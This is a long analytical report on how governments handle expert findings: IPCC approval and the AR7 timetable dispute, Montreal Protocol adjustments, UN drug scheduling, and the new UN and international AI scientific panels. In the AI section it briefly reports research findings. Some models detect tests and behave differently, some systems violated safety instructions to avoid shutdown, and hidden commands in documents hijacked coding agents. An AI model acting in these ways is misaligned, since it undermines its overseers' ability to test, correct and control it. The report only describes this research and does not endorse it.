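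Nobody has measured how much each feature of the IPCC's reports, including government approval, contributes to their credibility, and the reports combine them all. Approval seems most likely to matter to negotiators, who need to know what other governments have already conceded. The evidence that it matters to judges is weaker, and there is almost none that it matters to the public.

### The Himalayan glacier error

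The IPCC's 2007 report on impacts predicted that the Himalayas could lose all their glaciers by 2035. This was badly wrong, and the mistake became a scandal in early 2010, shortly after the release of the Climategate emails. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* reports that the two episodes led the IPCC to change its procedures and set up a task force to restore its credibility.

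The prediction was in a chapter of the long report, not in the summary that governments had approved. The episode therefore shows that expert review can miss a serious mistake, but it isn't evidence that line-by-line approval by governments can miss one too.

In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed how the IPCC works. According to O'Reilly's chapter, the council devoted a chapter of its report to how the IPCC evaluated evidence and described uncertainty, which the three working groups did differently. The council recommended that all three state how much evidence supports a finding and how far experts agree about it. The IPCC took this advice into account in its next two rounds of reports. The new standard was a sensible response to the glacier error, because authors who had to describe their evidence would have been more likely to notice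 how little they had.

The error does not seem to have done the IPCC much harm with negotiators. Governments cited the assessment containing the glacier prediction in Cancun in December 2010, less than a year after the scandal broke.

The public's reaction is harder to judge. *A Closer Look at Climate Change Skepticism* cites a poll in which the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in 2008 to 57% in 2010. A British poll found that belief in climate change had fallen from 91% in 2005 to 78%. These polls measured belief in warming, not trust in scientists. A severe recession had also begun in the meantime, so the scandals may explain only part of the change.

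Trust seems to have been more stable. Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists* reports that in 2006, 72% of Americans placed at least moderate trust in scientists' statements about the environment, compared with 74% in 2020. In Britain, a smaller controversy arose in September 2013, when the IPCC published its report on physical science and critics claimed that temperatures had barely risen for 15 years. Trust in climate scientists dipped but had recovered by the following year, according to YouGov's *Trust in climate scientists has recovered since controversies last year*. The approved summary had explained the apparent slowdown at greater length than the draft did, but this evidently did not prevent the controversy.

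The IPCC recovered from an error in a text that governments had not approved line by line, so approval cannot easily explain the recovery. A more likely reason is that the mistake concerned one region's glaciers and left the main conclusions intact. The IPCC also let outsiders examine its methods and then changed them. It might not recover so easily from an error in a central finding. O'Reilly and colleagues conclude that the IPCC's authority is "not guaranteed" and that the organisation must keep earning it.

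### The deadlock over the seventh assessment

Approval commits every government only because each could have refused. The IPCC also requires consensus on its timetable, with much worse results. In January 2024 governments agreed to publish the seventh assessment's synthesis report in 2029, but they have not agreed when to publish the three working group reports that come before it, which authors are already drafting. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row to end without agreement on the dates.

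The dispute is about the "global stocktake", a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. The second stocktake is due to end at a climate summit in late 2028 and should inform governments' next national targets. The delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed seven possible timetables to four, set out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026).

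| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya have resisted this, according to Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. Supporters of the 2028 date argue that governments should have the latest science before they set their next targets. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state told Carbon Brief that it was a "travesty" for a handful of countries to delay research that the envoy's people needed to save lives. Varadhan (2026), in *Top global climate science body suspends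 meeting without deal on major review*, reports that countries may have to decide their next steps without an agreed view on questions such as how far some warming might be reversible.

The other side argues that haste would exclude researchers and officials from developing countries. India said it was concerned about whether those countries' scientists could participate meaningfully and see their work properly represented, not about "mechanical or logistical" matters. It also denied that the IPCC exists mainly to serve the stocktake. Saudi Arabia complained of overlapping reviews, approval sessions too close together, and a work plan driven by "the political priorities of a select group". Kenya also stressed the inclusion of developing countries. Russia said waiting carried little risk of losing authors or of the research going out of date. Bomzan, who writes for the Third World Network,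 an organisation sympathetic to developing countries, points out that the IPCC selected the authors only in August 2025, which would leave them less than three years.

The concern about participation is reasonable, because many governments can send only one delegate to an approval session and rich countries supply more of the authors. But the least developed countries, which have the fewest officials and scientists to spare, want the earlier timetable, so India and Saudi Arabia cannot claim to speak for developing countries as a whole. Saudi Arabia also has an obvious interest in delaying a report on how to burn less oil, though that does not make its argument wrong or give any reason to doubt Kenya's motives.

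The earlier dates would also help the stocktake less than the dispute suggests. Its technical phase, in which experts examine the evidence, ends in June 2028, and under all four options the reports on impacts and mitigation would come out after that. Ministers could still use them at the summit. Antigua and Barbuda proposed publishing all three reports between February and April 2028, which would have been early enough for the experts but would have left the authors even less time.

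The argument that consensus produces credibility applies much better to findings than to dates. If governments voted on a sentence about sea level, those on the losing side could later say they had never accepted it. But India can be held to a report's contents without having agreed to its publication date. Hulme points out that courts and parliaments decide by majority and still have authority, and he suggests that the IPCC consider voting and minority reports. Voting only on the timetable would be a smaller change. Governments that lost the vote might withhold money or take less part in the work, and the IPCC would need consensus to change its rules to allow voting.

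Governments also failed to agree on a budget in Addis Ababa, which threatened to stop work at the end of the year. They met again online and agreed on a budget for 2027 early on 4 December, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). They put off talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea called the discussions an encouraging sign of the IPCC's resilience. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, told the French newspaper Le Figaro that the IPCC's press release was "optimistic", even "misleading", because work would continue only "under very difficult conditions".

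Skea had said in April that the IPCC could publish all the reports by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a later timetable have already got much of what they wanted without persuading the others, because governments decide by consensus and these countries could prevent a decision by continuing to disagree.

### The United States

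The United States has gone from qualifying its approval to leaving the IPCC. It sent no delegation to the panel's meeting in Hangzhou in February 2025. In January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the country's withdrawal from the IPCC, the United Nations climate convention and dozens of other international bodies.

American delegates helped approve the synthesis report's summary in March 2023, under President Biden, but the next administration still rejected the whole process. Approval in 2018 also did not stop an earlier administration from disowning some of the findings. A government can be embarrassed by its own past concessions, but a new president may be happy to repudiate his predecessor's. Approval therefore commits a government most when its policy is stable, or when it wants other countries to believe its policy is stable.

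Withdrawal also weakens the claim that all governments accept the IPCC's summaries. If the United States stays away when governments approve the seventh assessment, it will give up its chance to block or weaken a sentence, but other countries will not be able to cite US approval in later negotiations.

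## Treaties in which expert findings become binding

Governments can ignore a WHO recommendation or an IPCC summary without breaking any law. They have less freedom under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and under the United Nations drug conventions. In both systems, experts assess a chemical, governments vote on how strictly to control it, and the result binds even states that voted against it. This falls between recommending and triggering on the four levels of expert power, because governments generally need an expert finding before they can vote for new controls, but the finding has no legal effect until they vote.

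### The ozone panels and the adjustment rule

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* limits how much of these and related chemicals each country may produce and consume. The parties must review the limits at least every four years. Before each review, they convene panels of experts and decide who sits on them and what they examine. There are now three panels, which cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. Gehring (2007) notes in *Treaty-Making and Treaty Evolution* that governments accept assessments of this kind more readily than information from a single country, because experts from many countries have scrutinised them.

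Once the parties have the assessments, they can change the limits on any listed chemical through an "adjustment". They must receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting and make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, they may vote as a last resort. Counting only parties that are present and voting, an adjustment then needs the support of:

- two-thirds of all the parties
- a majority of the parties that operate under Article 5 of the Protocol, which are developing countries
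- a majority of the other parties, which are mostly developed countries

If 100 developing and 40 developed countries vote, an adjustment backed by 95 of the developing and 18 of the developed countries has 81% of the votes but still fails, because it needs a majority of the developed countries, or at least 21. The 1987 rule instead required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the heaviest users a veto. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced that condition with separate majorities of developing and developed countries, according to the text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme.

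An adjustment is "binding on all Parties", normally six months after the UN notifies them. Scott (2018), in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law*, reports that almost all environmental treaties let a state opt out of a change to a technical annex, and that the Montreal rule was the only exception so far. A government that cannot accept an adjustment must give a year's notice and leave the whole Protocol, and the remaining parties must then restrict trade with it in the controlled chemicals.

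The rule applies only to chemicals already on the list. To add one, the parties must amend the Protocol, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. At their meeting in September 1997, the parties adopted adjustments and an amendment. According to the United Nations notice, the adjustments would take effect automatically after six months, whereas the amendment needed 20 ratifications.

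### From assessment to obligation in 1995

The parties to the Montreal Protocol met in Vienna in December 1995 and changed several figures "on the basis of the assessments", according to their *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. One change corrected a scientific estimate, the "ozone-depleting potential" of the pesticide methyl bromide, which the parties lowered from 0.7 to 0.6. This number compares the damage a chemical does to the ozone layer with the damage done by the same weight of a standard CFC. Governments multiply tonnages by it when they calculate their consumption, so 1,000 tonnes of methyl bromide would count as 600 instead of 700.

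The parties also tightened the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry was using as less harmful substitutes for CFCs. The limit for a developed country had been its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 3.1% of its 1989 CFC consumption, both weighted by ozone-depleting potential. The parties cut the 3.1% to 2.8%. For an imaginary country that had consumed 50,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 2,000 of HCFCs in 1989, the limit fell from 3,550 weighted tonnes to 3,400. The difference of 150 weighted tonnes equals about 2,700 actual tonnes of HCFC-22, a common refrigerant.

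The parties adopted this change on 7 December 1995. The UN notified governments two months later, and the new limit became binding on all of them on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). This included any government that would have preferred to keep 3.1%.

The panels could estimate how much ozone a lower limit would save and what it would cost companies that had just bought HCFC equipment. Governments decided whether the saving was worth the cost, because atmospheric measurements could not show whether 2.8% or 3.1% was the right limit.

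Some adjustments have been much larger. The 1987 text required developed countries only to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 replaced this with a ban from 1996, with exemptions for uses the parties agreed were essential.

### How governments classify drugs

Under the drug conventions, the WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence reviews a substance's potential for abuse, its effects on health and its medical usefulness. The WHO then recommends which list, or "schedule", the substance should go on. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 governments, votes on the recommendation. Its decision binds every party to the treaty, including the many that have no seat on the Commission.

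The *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances*, which covers drugs such as amphetamines, makes the WHO's assessments "determinative as to medical and scientific matters". According to UNODC's *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020), the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs must accept those findings and may not rely on other medical opinions. The Commission may still refuse to control a substance, or choose a different schedule, for economic, social, legal or administrative reasons.

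The *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961*, which covers opium, cocaine, cannabis and similar drugs, gives governments less choice. They can only accept or reject what the WHO recommends. Apart from temporary controls, they cannot add a drug unless the WHO recommends adding it.

Both treaties require the WHO to make some value judgements as well as factual findings. For the strictest schedule of the 1961 convention, it must find that "substantial therapeutic advantages" do not offset a drug's dangers. Under the 1971 convention, it must find that abuse of the substance creates a problem "warranting" international control. Pharmacologists can measure how addictive a drug is, but deciding how much pain relief makes up for a given amount of addiction requires a value judgement. The Commission can vote to block the WHO's judgements, but under the 1961 convention it cannot substitute its own.

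### The cannabis vote of December 2020

Until 2020 cannabis was in both Schedule I and Schedule IV of the 1961 convention. Schedule IV is the strictest and lists the Schedule I drugs that the WHO considers especially dangerous and of little medical value. In January 2019 the WHO made eight recommendations on cannabis and related substances, including that cannabis be removed from Schedule IV but stay in Schedule I.

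The Commission postponed its vote twice and held a long series of consultations involving more than 600 experts from over 100 countries, according to UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020). It voted on 2 December 2020.

| WHO recommendation | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV | 27 | 25 | 1 | Accepted |
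| Add dronabinol, a form of THC (the main intoxicant in cannabis), to Schedule I of the 1961 convention | 23 | 28 | 2 | Rejected |
| Remove extracts and tinctures of cannabis from Schedule I | 24 | 27 | 2 | Rejected |
| State that preparations of mainly cannabidiol, with at most 0.2% THC, are not under international control | 6 | 43 | 4 | Rejected |

The other four recommendations failed along with the one on dronabinol. The WHO wanted to move THC from the 1971 convention to the 1961 one. Adding it to the 1961 convention needed a simple majority, but deleting it from the 1971 convention needed two-thirds. As a speaker explained in the debate recorded by CND Blog, the Commission could have ended up controlling the same substance under both treaties. It avoided this by making the later votes conditional on the first.

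The accepted recommendation would have failed if one government had switched from yes to no, or if it had needed the 36 votes that the 1971 convention requires. Most European members, the United States and India voted in favour, while Russia, China, Brazil, Japan and Nigeria voted against, according to the roll call published by the Commission on Narcotic Drugs (2021). TNI's *UN green lights medicinal cannabis but fails to challenge colonial legacy* reported that Russia had organised a group of countries, including 15 voting members, that opposed any change because they said it would cause confusion. The recommendation on cannabidiol, which is not intoxicating, was defeated with votes from the United States, Britain, France and Germany as well as Russia.

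The vote required states to change very little. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, so states must still limit it to medical and scientific purposes, license the people who make and trade it, require prescriptions, authorise each import and export, and report statistics. Its removal from Schedule IV ended two further duties that had depended on each government's own opinion: to adopt any special controls it thought necessary, and to ban cannabis outside research if it thought a ban was the best way to protect public health. Governments may still keep such a ban. Australia's Office of Drug Control describes the main effect as recognition that many countries use cannabis medically.

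Adding a new drug to a schedule has more practical effect, because every party must then license, restrict and monitor it. At its 68th session in 2025, the Commission placed six substances under control, according to ECOSOC's *Commission on Narcotic Drugs*.

### How a state can object or leave

The table compares the three sets of rules. ECOSOC, the UN's Economic and Social Council, can confirm, change or reverse the Commission's decisions.

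| | Montreal Protocol adjustments | 1961 drug convention | 1971 drug convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the facts | Expert panels that the parties convene | WHO | WHO, whose medical findings the Commission must accept |
| Who weighs the values | All the parties | The Commission, which can only accept or reject | The Commission, which can also choose another schedule |
| Who gives the order | Meeting of the parties | The Commission, by simple majority | The Commission, by two-thirds of its members |
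| When it binds | After six months | When a state receives notice | After 180 days |
| How to object | Vote against it | Request a review by ECOSOC within 90 days | Request a review within 180 days, or opt out in part |
| How to leave | One year's notice | Notice by 1 July, effective the next January | The same |

The partial opt-out in the 1971 convention is narrow. A government must cite "exceptional circumstances" and give its reasons, and it must still apply basic controls, such as licensing manufacturers and penalising violations.

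The 1961 convention has no such opt-out. It required countries to abolish the chewing of coca leaf, which is traditional in the Andes, so Bolivia left at the start of 2012 and rejoined a year later with a reservation that allowed the practice. The convention permits such a reservation unless a third of the parties object, and far fewer did.

### Whether agreeing to the rule gives it authority

These arrangements rest on the consent of states, not on the idea that experts may give orders because they know best. A government that joins the Montreal Protocol accepts its voting rule and list of chemicals, and so authorises later decisions that it may dislike. Scott argues that such treaties adapt the principle of consent without abandoning it, since states still consent "even if only at the point of ratification".

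Gehring also argues that rules made in advance are more likely to be fair. When governments write a procedure for many future cases, they do not know which cases will hurt them, so they have less reason to tilt it in their own favour. He compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society. The comparison is only partly right, as Gehring accepts, because governments in 1987 knew which of them had large chemical industries.

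Consent to a rule is also weaker when nobody can foresee its results. A country that joined the Protocol to halve its use of CFCs could have been bound to stop using them less than a decade later. But it had fair warning, because the preamble named their elimination as the ultimate objective. The drug conventions are harder to defend in this way, since many of today's governments inherited them from predecessors who ratified them decades ago. These governments can leave, but leaving over one drug would mean giving up the rest of the treaty. *Treaty Amendment Procedures*, a survey of environmental treaties, reports that some analysts worry that states with few diplomats could be bound without their consent, although others welcome an escape from the "tyranny of consensus".

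### Prior consent or cheap compliance

Even if prior consent makes these decisions legitimate, states may comply with them because compliance is cheap or substitutes are available. If consent explains compliance, states should accept expensive decisions within the agreed rule and resist decisions outside it. If cost explains compliance, they should resist expensive decisions whether or not the rule covers them.

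A dispute under the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste, is some evidence that consent matters. In 1994 its parties banned exports of hazardous waste from developed to developing countries by a simple decision. Some of them disputed whether a decision could change their legal obligations, because the treaty did not clearly allow this. A year later the parties adopted the ban again as an amendment, which each state could choose whether to ratify. It came into force only in 2019. But the ban also threatened a profitable trade, and some governments may have raised the legal objection because it sounded more respectable than defending that trade.

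The Montreal Protocol is better evidence that cost matters. Companies and governments were reluctant at first, when nobody knew how expensive the substitutes would be. At their 1990 meeting in London, the parties set up a fund, initially of $160 million to $240 million over three years, which now covers "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance in developing countries. Gehring reports that the agreement on the fund opened the way for important developing countries to join. The adjustment rule, in place since 1987, had not been enough to attract them. But the same meeting gave developing countries their separate majority in votes, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change was due to the money and how much to the fairer voting rule.

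States wanted exemptions when substitutes were lacking. The parties allowed continued "critical uses" of methyl bromide, and an environmental group sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for permitting more than the parties' decisions allowed. Unenumerated's *An international non-delegation doctrine* (2006) describes the judges' worry that, if those decisions were enforceable law, Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body. The court declined to enforce the decisions. Although the case concerned exemptions rather than adjustments, it shows that a government can agree to an international procedure without its courts treating every result as domestic law.

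Cannabis is the clearest case of states disregarding a rule they had accepted. The 1961 convention limits the drug to medical and scientific purposes, but Uruguay legalised recreational use in 2013 and Canada did so in 2018, once complying had become politically difficult. Both remained in the treaty and voted on the WHO's recommendations in 2020.

Cost therefore seems to explain compliance better than consent does, but consent probably explains why the losing side rarely denies that a decision is valid. The 25 governments that lost the cannabis vote could accept the result without changing their laws, so their acceptance is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to an expensive defeat. The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to let a majority impose heavy costs on them, but they appear to have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so the protocol doesn't show how states react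 to such a defeat either.

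## The scientific panels that now advise governments on AI

Two international bodies assess the evidence on AI for governments: the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the group that produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a series of government summits. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the other group. Neither body can give orders, so they have about as much formal power as the IPCC. Unlike the IPCC, they do not ask governments to approve any of their text. AI also has no treaty like the Montreal Protocol, under which governments turn expert findings into binding limits.

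### How the UN set up its panel

UN member states agreed in 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly founded it on 26 August 2025 without a vote. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve for three years "in their personal capacity", so they do not represent their governments or employers. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add shorter briefs, but its mandate excludes military AI.

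More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 of them, and in February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that the United States and Paraguay voted against and that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia and China voted in favour. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

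The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that AI governance was "not a matter for the UN to dictate". The panel may not set rules or prescribe policy, so her objection makes more sense as a worry about what might follow. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments discuss the panel's findings. The United States had made a similar complaint about the amended International Health Regulations, though they did not let the WHO order lockdowns. Two Americans sit on the panel despite their government's vote.

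The General Assembly can decide by majority, so the United States could not prevent the appointments. Governments as a group still have considerable influence over the panel. They appoint its members, its work depends on voluntary donations, and the Assembly may revise or end its mandate at a review in 2027.

### What the panel concluded about safeguards

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026. In its preliminary report, published on 1 July, the panel (2026) concluded that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a UN press release (2026).

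AI companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. Companies also set the level of risk at which they would hold a model back, and no outsider verifies it. The panel wrote that without independent testing of the kind medicines and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

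Tests are becoming less informative, so better access would not be enough. A model may have memorised the answers during training. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. A model could therefore get a good result because it is safe or because it detected the test.

The panel found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) will follow instructions. In laboratory experiments, some systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Outsiders can also take over an agent by hiding commands in the documents it reads, which worked in up to 84% of attempts against widely used coding agents. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, it can do almost nothing to prevent misuse. More than 40 types of law, standard and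 voluntary code apply to AI, but few include any measurement of whether they work.

The panel describes an "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, acting may be too late. How early to act depends partly on how strong the evidence must be to justify acting, so better evidence alone cannot settle the question.

In places the report goes beyond description. It states that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems, and it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments and AI developers. A panel that the UN created and supports is not well placed to make the second suggestion, even if it is sensible. In the press release, the panel's other co-chair, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, made a value judgement as well as a scientific one when she said that the risks to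 societies, to security and "to our species" were "too high".

### Disagreement, confidence and approval

The panel's task is to document disagreement as well as consensus. The report represents "a broad consensus", according to its disclaimer, and no member has to endorse every point. But it does not identify the points that members disputed or include any dissenting statements. The disagreements it does describe are mostly in published research. Economists' forecasts, for example, range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a roughly tenfold rise in output if machines did nearly all work. The panel also lists seven subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and how much it helps terrorists and other non-state groups create biological weapons.

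The report has no equivalent of the IPCC's scales for confidence and likelihood. The panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no probability. That "may" could mean 1% or 50%, so a government that would act at a 5% risk cannot tell whether the risk is that high. The members probably could not have agreed on one figure, and a single figure might have suggested more knowledge than anyone has, but they could have published the range of their estimates.

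Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object to the report's "smoothed broad consensus". They argue that an independent panel is valuable because it can make disputes visible, and ask the panel to explain how it reaches conclusions when members disagree. A commentary from Fudan University in China, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), praises the same feature as "a high degree of scientific consensus" reached in a very short time. But forty people from so many countries and disciplines are unlikely to have resolved all their differences in three months, and readers cannot see which ones remain.

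No government approved the text. The panel had full discretion over what to include, and according to the UN its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". UN staff organised the work and supported the drafting, but the drafters answered to the panel on content. Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's output. The UN's statements resolve that for this report, but they don't explain how the panel settles its internal disputes. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments left the panel to write its own procedures because they could not agree on detailed ones.

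The panel describes holding more than 60 online meetings and a three-day meeting in person to write the report, but it mentions no outside review and treats wider consultation with external experts as a later step. The report contains some mistakes that a reviewer would probably have caught. According to the executive summary, automated laboratories discover materials ten times as fast, but the body of the report claims only that they produce data ten times as fast. The summary also states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the body, the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940, and the finding applies only to the United States.

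These mistakes do not affect the warning about safeguards, but they are places where the summary does not match the underlying report. IPCC authors have to check for such mismatches when delegates go through a summary line by line. Ordinary peer review could also catch them, without giving governments a say.

### Members' ties to AI companies

Four of the panel's 40 members work for large American technology companies: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The UN's *Panel Members* also lists a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled Russian bank that develops AI models, and the founder of Alibaba Cloud, who now directs a Chinese research laboratory. Several other members co-founded smaller AI companies. At the appointment vote, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly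 appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

There is good reason to include some of these people, because a few companies know far more than anyone else about the most advanced models, and a panel without any of their scientists might misunderstand the technology. But the report also discusses those companies' products. Its section on open-source AI credits models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Sberbank, each of which employs a panel member or, in Alibaba's case, once did. Readers might therefore want to know what each member has at stake, although the section is not evidence of bias, since any fair survey of open models would mention most of them.

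People outside the large companies can also have interests. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI and could find it easier to raise money if concern about safety grew.

The negotiations made disclosure of conflicts of interest mandatory but may have narrowed what had to be disclosed. A June 2025 draft from the UN (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". The next draft, also from the UN (2025), required disclosure but referred only to "all conflicts of interest", which might allow candidates to leave out perceived conflicts. The final resolution kept that wording. It requires members to disclose their conflicts when they are nominated and throughout their term, but it does not require anyone to publish the disclosures or set up a committee to review them.

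Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations of interest. They note that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database and that the WHO discloses experts' interests before meetings. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee examines them. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its declarations and set up such a committee, with rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion.

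They also ask for more detail about money. The report lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund with wealth from the technology industry, but it does not give the amounts or any conditions. In September 2026 the British newspaper Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). A tie to a company's funder is weaker than a salary from the company, but people are more suspicious of such ties when they learn of them from a newspaper.

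Tucker and colleagues also criticize the panel for warning against relying on companies' tests of their own models and then relying on such evidence itself. This criticism is fair for the report's account of an Anthropic model that found decades-old flaws in widely used software, because much of that account comes from Anthropic. It is less fair for the estimate of how fast AI agents are improving, which comes from METR, an independent evaluator. Their complaint that the report gives too much prominence to advanced models and catastrophe also seems overstated. Six of the eight headings in the report's main chapter on evidence concern other subjects, such as inequality, languages, disinformation and human rights.

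### How governments received the report

Panel members presented the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that participants stressed adaptable rules, a narrower digital divide, technological cooperation and human rights. Hardly any government would object to these aims, so participants' support for them is weak evidence that governments accepted the panel's findings.

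Haitao Song, one of the panel's two Chinese members, presented its findings on governance. 王 and 陈 (2026), reporters for the Chinese state news agency, wrote in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* that he told delegates many developing countries lack the capacity to assess and audit AI systems, and that China was systematically helping them to build it through the UN. Only the first point is in the panel's report. Song is free to praise his government's programme, but delegates who had not read the report could easily have mistaken his praise for one of its findings. The news agency may also have emphasised the praise more than he did.

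Governments had wanted different things from the panel since the appointment vote. Digital Watch reported that China asked it to treat building countries' capacity as a "core issue", and Iran wanted it to hear the "voice of developing countries". Britain called trust in the panel's independence and rigour one of the "essential ingredients for the Panel's legitimacy". The report covers so many subjects that each government can cite the part it likes. At Geneva, no government seems to have publicly endorsed or disputed a particular finding about safeguards.

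Governments will be able to negotiate again before the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The dialogue's co-chairs must consult them and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. Unlike at the IPCC, governments will argue about emphasis after the scientists' text has been published. They will do so over a separate document, and the scientists' text will not change.

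### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after hosting an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The report is narrower than the UN report, focusing on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage those risks.

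Governments take part through an advisory panel, to which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts. These advisers comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what to change. The procedure resembles the IPCC's written review by governments, but no approval session follows.

Britain, China and the European Union were among the backers of the 2026 edition. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second. Backing is a much weaker commitment than approving an IPCC summary, because a government that backs the report supports the project and usually nominates an adviser but does not agree to any particular sentence.

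Agreement between the two bodies does not give governments two independent opinions. Bengio serves on both, and the UN panel cites the safety report for several of its most important claims, including the evidence dilemma, the dependence on developers' goodwill and the fragmented state of AI governance. This is proper, because the UN panel's job is to synthesise existing research. But if the safety report is wrong on one of these points, the UN report probably is too.

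### Whether an AI panel should copy the IPCC

The table compares the part that governments play in each body.

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | An elected bureau, mostly from nominees | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The chair |
| Governments' part in drafting | Written comments | No formal part | Their nominees comment |
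| Who settles the final text | Governments and authors, for the summary | The panel | The chair and writers |
| How often it reports | Every five to seven years | Every year | About every year |

Oweke argues that governments should have a larger role. In his view, they see a body as legitimate when it responds to their priorities and understands their circumstances, and scientists who work in complete isolation from governments may produce findings that policymakers ignore. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to provide some administrative guidance and have more say over nominations, while developed countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke also recognises that too much government involvement can damage scientific credibility, and he notes that approval at the IPCC has become increasingly difficult.

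The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise to secure "political buy-in", in which an Advisory Council could revise the report's language and approve the final version. The council would aim for consensus on the whole report but could approve it by a two-thirds vote, and each amendment would also need two-thirds. No single country could block a sentence, unlike at the IPCC. But if the council had 30 members, any 20 of them could delete a finding that the other ten and all the scientists wanted to keep.

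Tucker and colleagues regard line-by-line approval as the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem". An AI panel that used this procedure could easily have a dispute like the IPCC's in 2014 over emissions figures. The UN's AI report attributes 75% of the computing power in the world's largest known AI clusters to the United States and 15% to China, and warns that this concentration could threaten democracy and leave other countries dependent. Delegates from either country might well have asked for changes to that passage. The American government, which thinks the panel should not exist, would have had little reason to compromise.

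The other main argument against approval is speed. The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued, agents could complete tasks three to eight times as long after one year, and more than 1,000 times as long after six. An assessment that took as long as the IPCC's would be badly out of date by the time it was published.

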